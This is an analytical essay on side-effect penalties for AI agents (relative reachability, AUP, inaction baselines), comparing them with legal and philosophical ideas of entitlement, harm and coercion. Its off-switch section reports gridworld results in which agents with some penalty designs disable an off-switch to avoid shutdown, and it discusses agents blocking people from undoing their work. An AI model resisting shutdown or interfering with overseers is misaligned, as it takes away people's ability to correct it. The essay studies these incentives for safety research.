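The table assumes that the measure registers each difference and that the task reward doesn't already determine what the agent does. The first two people are better off under the stepwise baseline. They can rely on what the agent has done for them, because this baseline gives it no reason to undo its work. If the measure counts the loss of the vase or the fresh air, the agent is also penalized for taking it away again, which gives them something close to a claim to it.

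The stepwise baseline also makes the agent less likely to undo people's reactions to its actions. If someone comes over to read beside the open window, her chair is part of the baseline a minute later, and the robot has no continuing reason to move her. A robot with a good rollout may have foreseen the chair and been penalized for it when it opened the window, but that penalty applies only once, and the robot can't reverse it by driving her away.

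The owner of the food and the pedestrian do worse. They have some protection before the harm begins but none afterwards. When the robot pulls the plug, it is penalized for the food it predicts will spoil, so it will leave the plug alone if the food is worth more than the free socket. The penalty resembles damages set in advance as a lump sum, except that the robot can go on doing harm that would be easy to stop. If the measure penalizes gains as well as losses, the owner is worse off than with no protection, because the robot would be penalized for saving her food.

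In the Wigmore Street case, the confectioner had no right to go on making noise even after more than sixty years of it. Under the stepwise baseline, a change the agent makes becomes part of the baseline after a single step. Once the agent has unplugged the fridge, the baseline includes an unplugged fridge, and the owner has to notice and plug it back in.

She also depends on the agent's foresight. If the robot did not know that the socket served the fridge, it predicted no spoilt food and incurred no penalty for it. Suppose it finds out at 12:30, while the food is still cold. Under initial inaction, the discovery gives it a reason to plug the fridge back in, because the food in the imagined kitchen will stay fresh. Under the stepwise baseline, the fridge is off and the food will spoil in both kitchens, so the discovery gives the robot no reason to act.

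## What counts as a loss, and whose options are counted

After choosing a baseline, a designer still has to decide whether gains relative to it add to the penalty as well as losses, and whose gains and losses count. Two designers can therefore choose the same baseline and leave the person with the sandwich in different positions.

Let x be a goal's value in the baseline minus its value now. RR as published uses the truncated difference, max(x, 0), and AUP uses the absolute difference, |x|. If a goal is worth 8 in the baseline and 11 now, it adds 0 to the truncated difference and 3 to the absolute difference. Either rule can be used with either method and any baseline.

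### One sandwich, two states

In another example with undiscounted RR, a person is about to eat a sandwich. The robot can stand by or block her by putting the plate on a shelf she can't reach. The sandwich has two possible states, whole and gone. The robot can reach both states while the sandwich is whole, but only one once it is gone. Under the starting-state baseline, as before, the deviation is 0.5 if the robot stands by and 0 if it blocks her.

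Under both inaction baselines, she eats the sandwich. If the agent stands by, the outcome matches the baseline. If it blocks her, the reachability of "whole" rises from 0 to 1, an average gain of 0.5 with no loss.

| Baseline | Stand by, either rule | Block, truncated | Block, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Initial inaction | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

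The stepwise row assumes that the inaction rollouts run to the end. If the robot moves the plate before her first bite, the sandwich is still whole at that moment with or without the move, and the difference appears only when the rollouts reach the point where she would have eaten. The stepwise baseline applies its 0.5 penalty once, whereas the other two apply theirs at every step.

Under the starting-state baseline, the robot gains by blocking her whichever rule the designer picks, but under the inaction baselines the rule matters. The truncated difference leaves her with a liberty to eat but no claim against being blocked, because the robot loses nothing if its task leads it to block her. The absolute difference gives her something like that claim as well.

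The robot will override that claim if doing so gains it more reward than the penalty takes away. Suppose β is 4 and the plate is on the windowsill. The robot gets a reward of 10 for opening the window if it first moves the plate to the shelf, and 9 if it works around the plate, which takes longer. With the stepwise baseline and the truncated difference, moving the plate carries no penalty, so the robot moves it and she loses her lunch. With the absolute difference, moving the plate is worth only 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8, so the robot works around it. If working around the plate were worth only 7, she would lose her lunch under both rules.

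The sushi experiments do not reveal this gap. Measures that counted only losses scored near 1 there with both inaction baselines, even though the agent has no reason to spare the dish in the two-state calculation. The conveyor belt environment has many more than two states, and the agent may lose access to some of them by knocking the dish off the belt.

Suppose the robot has moved the plate and could now hand it back. Under the initial inaction baseline, handing it back incurs no penalty with the truncated difference and ends a recurring penalty with the absolute difference. Under the stepwise baseline, the comparison is with the robot doing nothing now, which would leave the sandwich on its shelf. If the robot hands it back, the sandwich gets eaten and the robot can no longer reach the state "whole", so it incurs a penalty of 0.5 under either rule. The stepwise baseline with the truncated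 difference therefore penalizes the robot for returning her lunch but not for taking it.

### Eaten or thrown away

The two-state description does not distinguish a sandwich in her stomach from one in the bin. A robot that throws her lunch away before she can eat it therefore matches both inaction baselines and incurs no penalty under either rule.

A designer can separate the cases with three states: whole, eaten and binned. From "whole" the robot can reach all three, since it could hand her the plate or empty it into the bin. From "eaten" or "binned" it can reach no other state. With "eaten" as the baseline, the deviations are as follows.

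| What the robot does | Truncated | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Stands by | 0 | 0 |
| Puts the sandwich on the shelf | 0 | 2/3 |
| Throws it away | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The truncated difference now gives her some protection against losing her lunch for good, but still none against having to wait for it. If she leaves for work while the sandwich is on the shelf, the robot can no longer bring about the state in which she has eaten it, and the truncated deviation rises from 0 to 1/3. Discounted RR would count the delay itself, but only slightly.

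The absolute difference is the same for keeping the sandwich and for destroying it, because it adds up changes regardless of whether anyone could reverse them.

It also penalizes improvements. Suppose a kitchen drawer has jammed, and the robot frees it while cleaning. The robot can now reach states with the drawer open. If it could also jam the drawer again, the calculation is the same as for blocking the person in the two-state case, and the robot incurs a penalty of 0.5. Under the initial inaction baseline, it incurs that penalty every minute, which gives it a reason to jam the drawer again. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that counting gains can hinder an agent from making desirable changes more than counting losses alone would.

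### Who may switch the agent off

Turner and colleagues wanted to count gains as well as losses so that the penalty would discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that has been shut down cannot pursue any goals. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides in the factory becomes better able to pursue nearly every auxiliary goal than it would be in the baseline. Hiding causes no loss, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage it.

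Their 2019 Correction gridworld tests for this. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, but unless it disables an off-switch, the episode ends after two steps, before it can reach the goal. Disabling the switch takes 2 points off a hidden score, so the best the agent can do is leave the switch alone and fail at its task.

| Agent | Baseline | Counts gains | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
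| AUP | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Leaves it alone |
| AUP without rollouts | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Disables it |
| AUP, losses only | Stepwise inaction | No | Disables it |
| AUP, initial inaction | Initial inaction | Yes | Leaves it alone |
| AUP, starting state | Starting state | Yes | Disables it |
| RR | Initial inaction | No | Disables it |
| No penalty | None | – | Disables it |

The losses-only agent differs from the full AUP agent in nothing but the rule, so the rule explains its failure.

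The agent without rollouts fails because of how AUP values actions. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is staying switched on, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and γ is 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect 1/(1 − γ) = 250. If it does nothing now, AUP assumes it will pursue that goal optimally from the next step on. It would then disable the switch one step later and collect 249, a difference of only 1. A rollout instead assumes the agent keeps doing nothing until the shutdown happens, so the comparison is between 250 and roughly 0. Without rollouts, the agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that setting it never ended an episode by reaching its goal in any of the gridworlds.

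Krakovna and colleagues tested the same environment with their own agents. With the initial inaction baseline, the versions of RR and attainable utility that counted only losses disabled the switch, while those that also counted gains left it alone. This held for RR with or without discounting. Undiscounted RR that counts only losses had passed their sushi, vase and box tests with this baseline, so a designer relying on those tests would have chosen an agent that resists being switched off.

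With every starting-state penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible, but Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled it. The result for gains and losses also depends on how shutdown works. Krakovna and colleagues report that it does not hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues. They had no results there for the stepwise baseline because their way of computing rollouts assumes a deterministic environment, which this gridworld is not.

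An overseer reaching for the switch is in the same position as the person reaching for the sandwich. Under an inaction baseline with the truncated difference, she is free to press it, but the agent is also free to disable it first. If the measure also counts gains, she has something like a claim that the agent leave the switch alone. Turner and colleagues did not use these terms, but they wanted the designers to remain able to correct the agent.

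Her claim covers only a shutdown that would happen without the agent's help. If she tells the robot to switch itself off, doing nothing means staying on, so obeying removes every option it has. Under the usual AUP scaling, the penalty for obeying is the full λ. Turner and colleagues intended something close to this, since they wanted an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to shut itself down. The claim also belongs to anyone about to press the switch, so a burglar who wants the robot out of the way gets the same protection as its owner.

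### Whose options the agent preserves

RR and AUP both measure only what the agent itself could reach or achieve. They include the person at the table only as part of the world the agent acts on. RR counted the loss of her lunch only because the robot could have handed it to her.

Suppose the robot screws the lid onto a jam jar so tightly that she can't open it. The robot can loosen or tighten the lid whenever it likes, so it can reach either state from the other. The undiscounted deviation is therefore 0 whichever baseline and rule the designer chooses, even though she can no longer get at the jam. But a robot that wears out its own gripper loses many options and gets a large penalty, even if nobody in the house needed the gripper.

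Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward, the agent pursues it, and the designers correct their mistakes. They measure the agent's abilities because an agent that has kept its options open can still do what the corrected reward specifies. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, including the one the designers should have specified. In their experiments, even five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects.

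On this account, the protected party is whoever gives the agent its next instructions. Other people benefit where their options overlap with the agent's, as they often do in a shared room. If the robot breaks the vase, for example, nobody can put flowers in it. The overlap shrinks with distance. In the comments on Vika's 2020 post, Turner pointed out that AUP's calculations would never include vases on the other side of the planet, so an agent could break them without penalty.

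He did not think this fatal, because he cared more about stopping a very capable agent from seizing power, and he thought limiting the agent's own gains in power was enough to do that. Koen Holtman, another commenter, replied that power-seeking becomes catastrophic when at least two parties with different goals share an environment, so he wanted models that include them. Holtman's requirement is hard to avoid for entitlements, because an entitlement holds between two parties, and a measure that contains only one party's options cannot represent what the other is owed.

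### Counting other people's options

Some researchers have put other people into the calculation. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had an agent estimate another agent's rewards by imagining itself in the other's place, which works only if the two share some rewards. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead gave the agent a set of value functions V, each describing how well somebody who acts afterwards might do from a given state. In the version that counts only losses, the agent receives an extra reward at the end of its task in proportion to

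Σ P(V) · min( V(s′), V(s₀) )

where s′ is the final state, s₀ is the starting state and P(V) is the probability of each value function. In one of their gridworlds, several agents want to play with a doll. An agent rewarded for the others' average outcome leaves the doll nearer to most of them. With the formula above, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would put one of the others further away. That one agent's existing access prevails over everyone else's convenience, so the starting-state baseline still decides who wins even when the measure counts other people's options.

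The designer also sets a "caring coefficient" for each person. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) repeat an example from their earlier work in which Alice loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through her garden. An agent whose coefficient for Alice is 0 takes the short cut through the garden, and with a coefficient of 1 it goes around. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, because a single trespass by Bob would otherwise count as a loss of 200. Bob then has to take the long way too. The method needs a way to compare points between people. It also needs a realistic set of value functions, and Alamdari and colleagues do not explain how to obtain one.

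In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) study an assistant that helps one user while a bystander shares the space. They measure the bystander's empowerment, meaning how much information her actions carry about what happens next. If she is equally likely to reach for the sandwich or leave it, and it disappears exactly when she reaches for it, her choice carries one bit. If the robot has locked the sandwich away, her choice carries none. An assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 96% of randomly generated gridworlds, depending on the set-up. Yang and colleagues argue that RR and AUP can miss such losses, because a state may remain reachable even when the bystander can no longer affect whether it comes about. Their measure still needs a baseline, which is the bystander's empowerment under a reference assistant,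 such as one that acts at random.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, have the agent increase human power directly. Their metric, which their 2025 paper *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* bases on a compromise between reachability and attainable utility, is

I = log₂ Σ C²

where C is the discounted probability that a person attains a given goal, and the sum runs over all her possible goals. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of four goals has 2 bits of power. Because the sum does not record which goals these are, a robot could swap her sandwich for an equally accessible apple without reducing her power. Krakovna and colleagues raised the same objection to penalizing a fall in the agent's own empowerment. The metric protects how much choice she has, but gives her no claim to a particular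 lunch.

Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to the people with the least power when they combine power across people. At one setting of their inequality parameter, if four people each have one bit of power, no gain to three of them can compensate for taking away the fourth person's only bit. They also mention requiring that human power never fall below its initial level, which would bring back a starting-state baseline.

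Their agent treats an off-switch differently than an AUP agent does. In a model where the robot helps one person, they find that for most parameter values the robot would keep a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently reduce the person's power. An AUP agent that counts gains has a reason to leave both buttons alone, since disabling either would increase its own options.

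## Whether a default can be neutral between the parties

Both inaction baselines seem neutral because the designer has to say only what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, not which outcome is better. If that answer does not depend on anyone's interests, it would be misleading to call the resulting protection an entitlement that the designer granted.

Vika defended a view close to this in 2020, in the discussion of the car and the red light. The commenter adamShimi, who wanted good and bad defaults treated differently, suggested that the measure should assign a value to the baseline. The agent would then be penalized for disturbing a good default and have an incentive to depart from a bad one.

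Vika had two reasons for basing the baseline on what happens by default rather than what should happen. First, the baseline is meant to filter out effects that the agent did not cause, because an agent penalized for those effects would have a reason to interfere. Second, to specify what should happen, people would usually have to supply information about each particular environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid. Turner asked how you would know what should happen. adamShimi thought the answer was fairly clear for the car, where a death matters more than braking, but less clear for the open front door.

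He also had the intuition that it matters whether an agent's inaction kills someone or leaves them alive. Vika attributed this partly to the word "killing", which implies responsibility, and she did not hold an undeployed agent responsible for a death. She asked whether the puzzle would remain if he described someone dying while the agent did nothing.

Her filter is neutral only if "doing nothing" has one definite meaning and a comparison with it identifies what the agent caused. Her conclusion about responsibility also requires that the agent had no duty to act.

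### Several ways of doing nothing

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that is never turned on, while Krakovna and colleagues imagine one that takes a do-nothing action (a "noop") at every step. In the stepwise baseline, the agent is switched off for a single step. These definitions of inaction hardly differ in a gridworld, because an agent that stays on its square doesn't affect the rest of the board. On AXRP, Krakovna said that doing nothing is "not so well defined" in the real world, which she counted among the obstacles to using such measures there.

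Suppose the household robot is steadying a ladder with someone on it, and another person calls from the hall for help with a suitcase. If doing nothing means losing power, the robot's arm goes limp in the baseline and the climber falls. The robot can then let go and fetch the suitcase without being penalized for her fall. If doing nothing means receiving no new commands, the motors hold their position and she stays up, so the robot is penalized for letting go. Whether the penalty protects her depends on a decision an engineer may have made when choosing the arm's brakes.

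Over longer periods, the designer also has to guess how people would have managed without the agent. Krakovna told AXRP that if an agent acts continuously, the world in which it did nothing all along becomes increasingly different from the real one, until the comparison no longer seems relevant. After two years without a robot, a family might have hired a cleaner or put up with the dust. The robot's impact includes a cleaner's lost wages only if the family would have hired one.

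### Coffee on a winding road

Even a precisely defined default can filter out the wrong effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee while driving.

The rollout formula for the stepwise baseline gives almost the same result. Suppose the passenger's seat has a value of 1 while clean and 0 once stained or wrecked, and γ is 0.9. On a straight road, the seat would stay clean if the agent did nothing, so spilling the coffee produces a deviation of 1. On a bend where the seat would stay clean for only two steps before the car crashed, the deviation is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. With γ at 0.99, it falls to about 0.02. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, it also penalizes the agent for steering, because every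 turn of the wheel saves a car that would have crashed by default.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that following the road would be a better default, but they expect this to be hard to define without reference to the task. The default would also need a speed and a rule about giving way to cyclists, both of which affect other road users.

The winding road is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces a result before another would have produced it anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Bradley, in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. If we compare only the two outcomes, the heart attack made no difference, even though it killed him.

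Beckers and colleagues solve this with a definition of causation that lets us hold some facts fixed at their actual values. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

The same step would work for the coffee. The car did not in fact crash, so we can hold that fixed and remove the spill, which leaves the seat clean. The agent therefore caused the stain, although the noop baseline filters it out. So the baseline fails at attributing effects, which is what Vika uses it for, regardless of what should have happened. But this remedy also requires someone to choose the variables and write equations for how they affect one another. Working out causes in such a model is intractable in general, though Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to be small enough for a computer to check every possibility.

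### A carer that stands by

An agent that always takes the noop matches both inaction baselines and never incurs a penalty. This makes sense for a robot vacuum cleaner, which rarely hurts anyone by staying in its dock, but a carer can do serious wrong by doing nothing.

Suppose a family buys a robot in January to look after an old man. His daughter used to visit every morning, but she stops because the robot is there. One day he drops his heart tablets under the sofa, out of reach, and the robot does nothing. The deviation measure records whether he takes his tablets.

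| Meaning of "doing nothing" | The daughter that Tuesday, in the baseline | Penalty for standing by |
|---|---|---|
| Never deployed | Still calls in, and picks up the tablets | Yes |
| Noop at every step since January | Calls in if she has noticed that the robot does nothing | Only if she has noticed |
| Off for one step | At home, relying on the robot | No |

The man lost the help he used to get when the robot arrived, but only the never-deployed baseline is sure to count that loss. If the baseline is the robot switched off for one step, the robot isn't penalized for doing nothing, because the family trusts it and wouldn't step in. If the measure also counts gains as impact, the robot would even be penalized for fetching the man's tablets.

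The usual answer is to put the duty into the task. Krakovna said on AXRP that the reward function specifies what to do and the impact measure specifies what not to do. A designer can reward the robot for making sure that the man takes his tablets at eight, but the man may also fall in the bath, leave a pan on the stove or choke on a biscuit. A designer who tried to list every duty to prevent such accidents would face the problem that impact penalties were meant to avoid.

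Formal definitions of harm face a similar difficulty. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, compares what someone did with a default action, much as an impact penalty does. Beckers and colleagues object that, on this definition, nobody who takes the default action can do harm. They imagine a doctor prescribing a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the patient's original illness. The doctor has accidentally harmed the patient. But if the default is to follow clinical guidelines, and the guidelines recommended the drug, the doctor did no harm under this definition. Likewise, if a carer robot's default is inaction, it cannot be penalized for doing nothing.

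### What Robin could expect

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default level of utility, a number for how well off someone is. On their definition, an event harms a person if she ends up below the default and the event, rather than some alternative to it, caused her to get this outcome instead of a better one. Failing to act can count as such an event, as when someone promises to water a neighbor's plants and doesn't.

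In their examples, whether an act counts as harm depends largely on the default. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, and he has none because of Batman's decision, but it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him. Robin is apparently not "entitled to expect golf clubs", so the default is to have none. The default changes if Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his caddy for years, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. The default is then to receive the clubs, and Batman harms Robin by keeping them.

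Beckers and colleagues make the same point about a customer who leaves no tip. He harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The causes are the same in both restaurants, and the amounts of utility can be too. Only the default differs, and they offer no general recipe for choosing it. They count this flexibility as an advantage because it lets people who disagree about harm say exactly what they disagree about.

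By this test, the robot that ignores the tablets harms the old man if he is entitled to expect its help. If a vacuum cleaner with a gripping arm happened to be in the room, it would not harm him by ignoring the tablets, even if it could reach them just as easily.

People can also disagree about which alternatives to consider. In another of their examples, an autonomous car finds a stationary car in its path. It is built to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over after an alert, but it will crash in 8, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob's utility is 0.5. It would have been 0 if the cars had collided and 1 if he had escaped unhurt, and the default is 1. The manufacturer gave the car only two options in such cases, hitting the fence or doing nothing. On that model the car harmed Bob, but the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified because doing nothing would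 have left him worse off. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt.

A noop baseline favors the manufacturer because it compares the fence only with the collision and leaves out the alert that Bob wanted.

*Counterfactual harm* replies that a default utility produces false alarms, since some actions cause a person to end up below the default without intuitively harming her. It also argues that the stricter version of the default-based definition, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse, is close to the paper's own definition with a cut-off added. Under either definition, someone still has to supply a default.

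### Threats and offers

Philosophers had faced much the same choice in defining coercion. A gunman who demands a wallet threatens to leave his victim worse off, and a definition has to specify worse off than what. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, accounts that follow Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion typically compare the victim's prospects with a baseline, the situation before the demand.

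In Nozick's hard case, an owner regularly beats his slave. One day he says he will not beat the slave tomorrow if and only if the slave now does a certain thing. This is an offer when compared with the normal course of events, in which the slave would be beaten anyway, but a threat when compared with the morally expected course, in which nobody would beat him. When the two courses differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

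An inaction baseline is closer to the normal course of events, since it takes existing practices as given. If a robot has locked someone out of the pantry for a month, the stepwise baseline includes the locked door, so letting her in counts as an improvement. Nozick's rule, which uses whichever course of events the recipient prefers, would correct this, but it assumes a single recipient. The two people who want the same sandwich prefer different courses of events, so a designer would have to choose between them before applying the rule.

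A moral baseline is also open to the objection that it can be applied only after the moral question is settled. In the old dispute about whether employers coerce workers into accepting low wages, the two sides would have to settle whether the wages were unjust before they could say whether the workers were being coerced, and by then little would depend on whether they were. Turner's question supports a similar objection in the case of AI. A designer who already knew what should happen could reward the agent for bringing it about, and would have much less need for an impact penalty.

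### The bakers' hours

A baseline that avoids moral judgment can still contain entitlements that somebody created. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued this about the US Supreme Court in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Court struck down a state law that limited bakers to 60 hours of work a week. According to Bernstein's summary in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), Sunstein argued that the judges mistook the common-law market, a legal construct, for part of nature and used it as the baseline for judging the state's actions.

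According to this argument, the state was already acting before it passed any law about hours. Courts enforced the employer's ownership of the ovens and his contract with the baker. If the baker took bread home without paying, the police would come. A limit on hours replaced one set of legal rules with another. A judge who treated the old rules as inaction could strike down the new ones as interference, which favored employers who wanted longer hours.

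Bernstein disputed parts of the history in *Lochner's Legacy*. Sunstein conceded in *Reply* (2003) that *Lochner's Legacy* "was not a work of legal history" and called Bernstein's article extremely valuable, though he thought it left out too much about how the Court understood the states' power to regulate. The concession leaves the argument about baselines largely intact, because it does not depend on what particular judges believed in 1905.

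A machine's inaction can contain entitlements in the same way. Suppose an agent runs the locks in an apartment building, and the landlord wants to keep out a tenant who is behind on her rent. If the installer wired the doors to stay locked unless the agent opens them, she is outside in the noop baseline, and the agent incurs no penalty for leaving her there. If the installer wired them to stay open unless the agent locks them, she is inside in the baseline, and the agent is penalized for shutting her out. The agent does nothing in either baseline, so the wiring determines whether the baseline favors the landlord or the tenant. As with Coase's confectioner and doctor, someone had to decide which party to favor before the two could bargain.

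### What a causal default is good for

The inaction counterfactual is still useful for working out what the robot caused. A family that wants to know how much of the mess in their kitchen the robot made can compare the kitchen with one where the robot stood still, provided they agree on what standing still means and watch for cases like the coffee. That comparison can be fair to everyone, because working out who caused what does not yet burden anyone. But once the designer multiplies the result by β and subtracts it from the reward, the robot acts differently, and some people have to put up with things it would otherwise have avoided or repaired.

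A defender of the inaction baseline can accept that no default is neutral. Any rule for penalizing the agent leaves somebody worse off than another rule would, and so does having no penalty. It therefore makes sense to choose a rule that requires the designer to know little about what people value. Four people sharing a home form six pairs, and if each pair could disagree about any of 20 objects, there are 120 possible disputes. A designer who wanted the baseline to show what should happen would have to judge all of them, and repeat the process for every other home. A causal default requires the designer to forecast what people will do, but not to judge who deserves to get their way.

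A default of not intervening also doesn't single out any particular person for better treatment. Someone who loses a sandwich today because the robot stood aside may get one tomorrow for the same reason. If people change places often enough, they could all agree to the rule in advance, even though it favors one party in each dispute.

This argument is strong when everyone involved can manage without help. It is weaker for people who depend on the agent to act, because they don't switch sides with the others. The old man will lose out whenever he drops something, since he can never reach it on his own.

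The designer also cannot avoid value judgments. In Stuart Armstrong's example, discussed on the podcast AXRP, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water was ordinary, perhaps nobody cares, but if it was special, its owner has lost something. Whichever baseline the designer uses, the measure can distinguish these cases only with information about what people want.

Even the reason for filtering out other people's actions rests on a value. Krakovna told AXRP that interference "has a lot to do with things like human autonomy". Autonomy is a better defense of the inaction baseline than neutrality, because most people want to get on with their lives without a machine obstructing them. But protecting autonomy in this sense does little to help the man with the tablets. The robot is not stopping him from reaching under the sofa, and a family that bought it to look after him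 would want a default in which it helps.

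## Ways to state entitlements openly

Researchers have proposed several ways to make part of the decision about whom to protect explicit, instead of leaving it all to the choice of baseline. For example, a family that wants a carer robot to help by default can define the default to include helping, and a designer who wants a rescued vase to stay safe can write that into the reward. Each method needs some of the information about people's values that impact measures were meant to do without.

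### Paying for as long as the job stays done

Under the initial inaction baseline, the robot received 50 points for rescuing the vase from the conveyor belt and then gained by putting it back. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues proposed keeping this baseline but changing the task reward, so that the robot would get 1 point for every state in which the vase is intact (or off the belt) instead of a single reward for the rescue.

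Whether this works depends on the size of the penalty. As before, suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step the vase differs from the baseline. It can keep the vase safe for 18 steps or put it back after 2. In the last three rows, it earns the task reward on each step the vase is safe.

| Task reward | Never rescues | Puts the vase back | Keeps it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, once | 0 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 50 − 18 = 32 |
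| 0.5 a step | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 9 − 18 = −9 |
| 1 a step | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 18 − 18 = 0 |
| 3 a step | 0 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 54 − 18 = 36 |

A robot that keeps the vase safe for n steps scores n(r − p), where r is the reward per step and p is the penalty per step. It gains by keeping the vase safe only if r exceeds p. With a penalty of 1, the suggested reward of 1 leaves it indifferent, and with a smaller reward it does best by letting the vase break.

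The designer settles the conflict in favor of whoever benefits from the finished task. If the robot earns 3 points for each minute the window is open, it no longer gains by shutting the window while someone is enjoying the fresh air.

However, the robot now gains by stopping anyone else from shutting the window. If a person gets cold and closes it, the robot loses 2 points a minute, net of the penalty it no longer incurs. The interference test does not detect this incentive, because the test removes the task reward. The shutdown problem that Lindner and colleagues raised has the same source, since switching the robot off would also end its reward. A more careful designer could reward the robot for each minute that the window is open or a resident has chosen to shut it. That wording explicitly defines who may shut the window, and the designer would need something like it for every task.

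### Restarting the baseline at each reward

Vika's hybrid, which restarts the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward, suits designers who cannot write such a reward. After the robot rescues the vase, the new baseline has the vase standing beside the belt. Ignoring any penalties from rollouts, a robot that leaves the vase there ends with its 50 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt after 2 steps and the vase breaks, it loses 1 point for each of the remaining 16 steps and ends with 34.

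A newsletter summary of the proposal first described the new baseline as the last state in which the agent earned a reward. Vika corrected this, because a fixed record of that state would be another starting-state baseline. Her baseline is how the world would be if the agent had done nothing from that state onwards, so it keeps changing over time.

The designer decides when rewards arrive, probably with only the task in mind, but each reward also sets a deadline for repairs. If the robot unplugs the fridge at 12:15 and earns its reward at 12:20, it gains by plugging the fridge back in only during those five minutes. After that, the baseline includes the unplugged fridge. The rollout at the reset adds a penalty for the food the robot expects to spoil, which gives the robot a reason to restore the power before it earns the reward. If the robot needs the socket until it finishes the task, the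 fridge stays unplugged.

### A default that does something

Another option is to replace the noop with a competent policy. On the winding road, a default that drove properly would make the agent responsible for the spilled coffee. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe, but expect this to take a long time and sometimes be impossible. They regard finding safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use impact penalties there.

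A competent default can also create duties to help. In the case of the old man who drops his tablets, we can set the deviation to 1 if the robot's actions change whether he takes them, compared with the default.

| Default for this step | Does he take them in the default? | Robot stands by | Robot fetches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | No | 0 | 0, or 1 if gains count |
| A carer who picks up what he drops | Yes | 1 | 0 |
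| Phone his daughter, who says to fetch them | Yes | 1 | 0 |

The second and third defaults give him something close to a claim to the robot's help. Anyone who wanted the robot for something else at that moment is worse off. The experts who write the policy decide whether tablets come before a ringing doorbell.

The phone call resembles Kosoy's always-delegating agent, which Marklund and colleagues mention as a benchmark for performance. As a baseline for impact, it would protect whatever the chosen human would have decided, so somebody would still have to choose between the daughter and the old man.

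Turner's trained "dumber" policy would also replace the noop, but it requires less expert input. AUP would then amount to improving on the dumb policy, because the agent would depart from ordinary conduct only where the task reward outweighed the penalty. Nobody has to write the policy's rules, but whoever picks its training examples decides whose habits become the default. If the examples come from a care home where staff leave dropped tablets until the next round, the robot can leave them too without penalty.

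Designers of language-model agents face this choice because many of the settings in which these agents work have no obvious noop. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the AUP penalty to such agents. They assign every state s a default action a₀(s) and have a group of overseers, usually weaker models, score it alongside the agent's other options. The penalty for action a is

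Σᵢ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀(s)) |

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. This is a stepwise baseline with a chosen action in place of the noop. In their coding test, the default was a minimal attempt at the problem. In text-based games with no do-nothing move, it was the option with the fewest ethical violations, so somebody had to decide what counted as a violation before the baseline existed.

Overman and Bayati's guarantee on the agent's long-run failure rate assumes that the default never causes the kind of failure the designer wants to limit. They acknowledge that such a default can be hard to find. The default may also be unhelpful. On 300 coding problems, always taking the minimal attempt solved 12%, while always taking the most thorough attempt solved 29%, even though the experimenters had deliberately made about half of the thorough attempts untrustworthy. Four different defaults all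 kept the failure rate within 1.1 percentage points of its target. This is reassuring about how often such an agent fails, but two defaults with the same failure rate can still burden different people.

### Weights on what people value

RR treats every state as equally worth reaching. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state a weight wₛ, which an agent could learn from human feedback, since people value access to some states much more than others:

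d(sₜ; bₜ) = Σₛ wₛ · max( R(bₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

Suppose the sandwich can be whole, eaten or binned, and the baseline is "eaten". In this example, "eaten" has a weight of 0.8 and the other two states have 0.1 each, compared with equal weights of 1/3 each.

| What the robot does | Losses only, equal | Losses only, weighted | Losses and gains, equal | Losses and gains, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
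| Puts it on the shelf | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.2 |
| Throws it away | 1/3 | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.9 |

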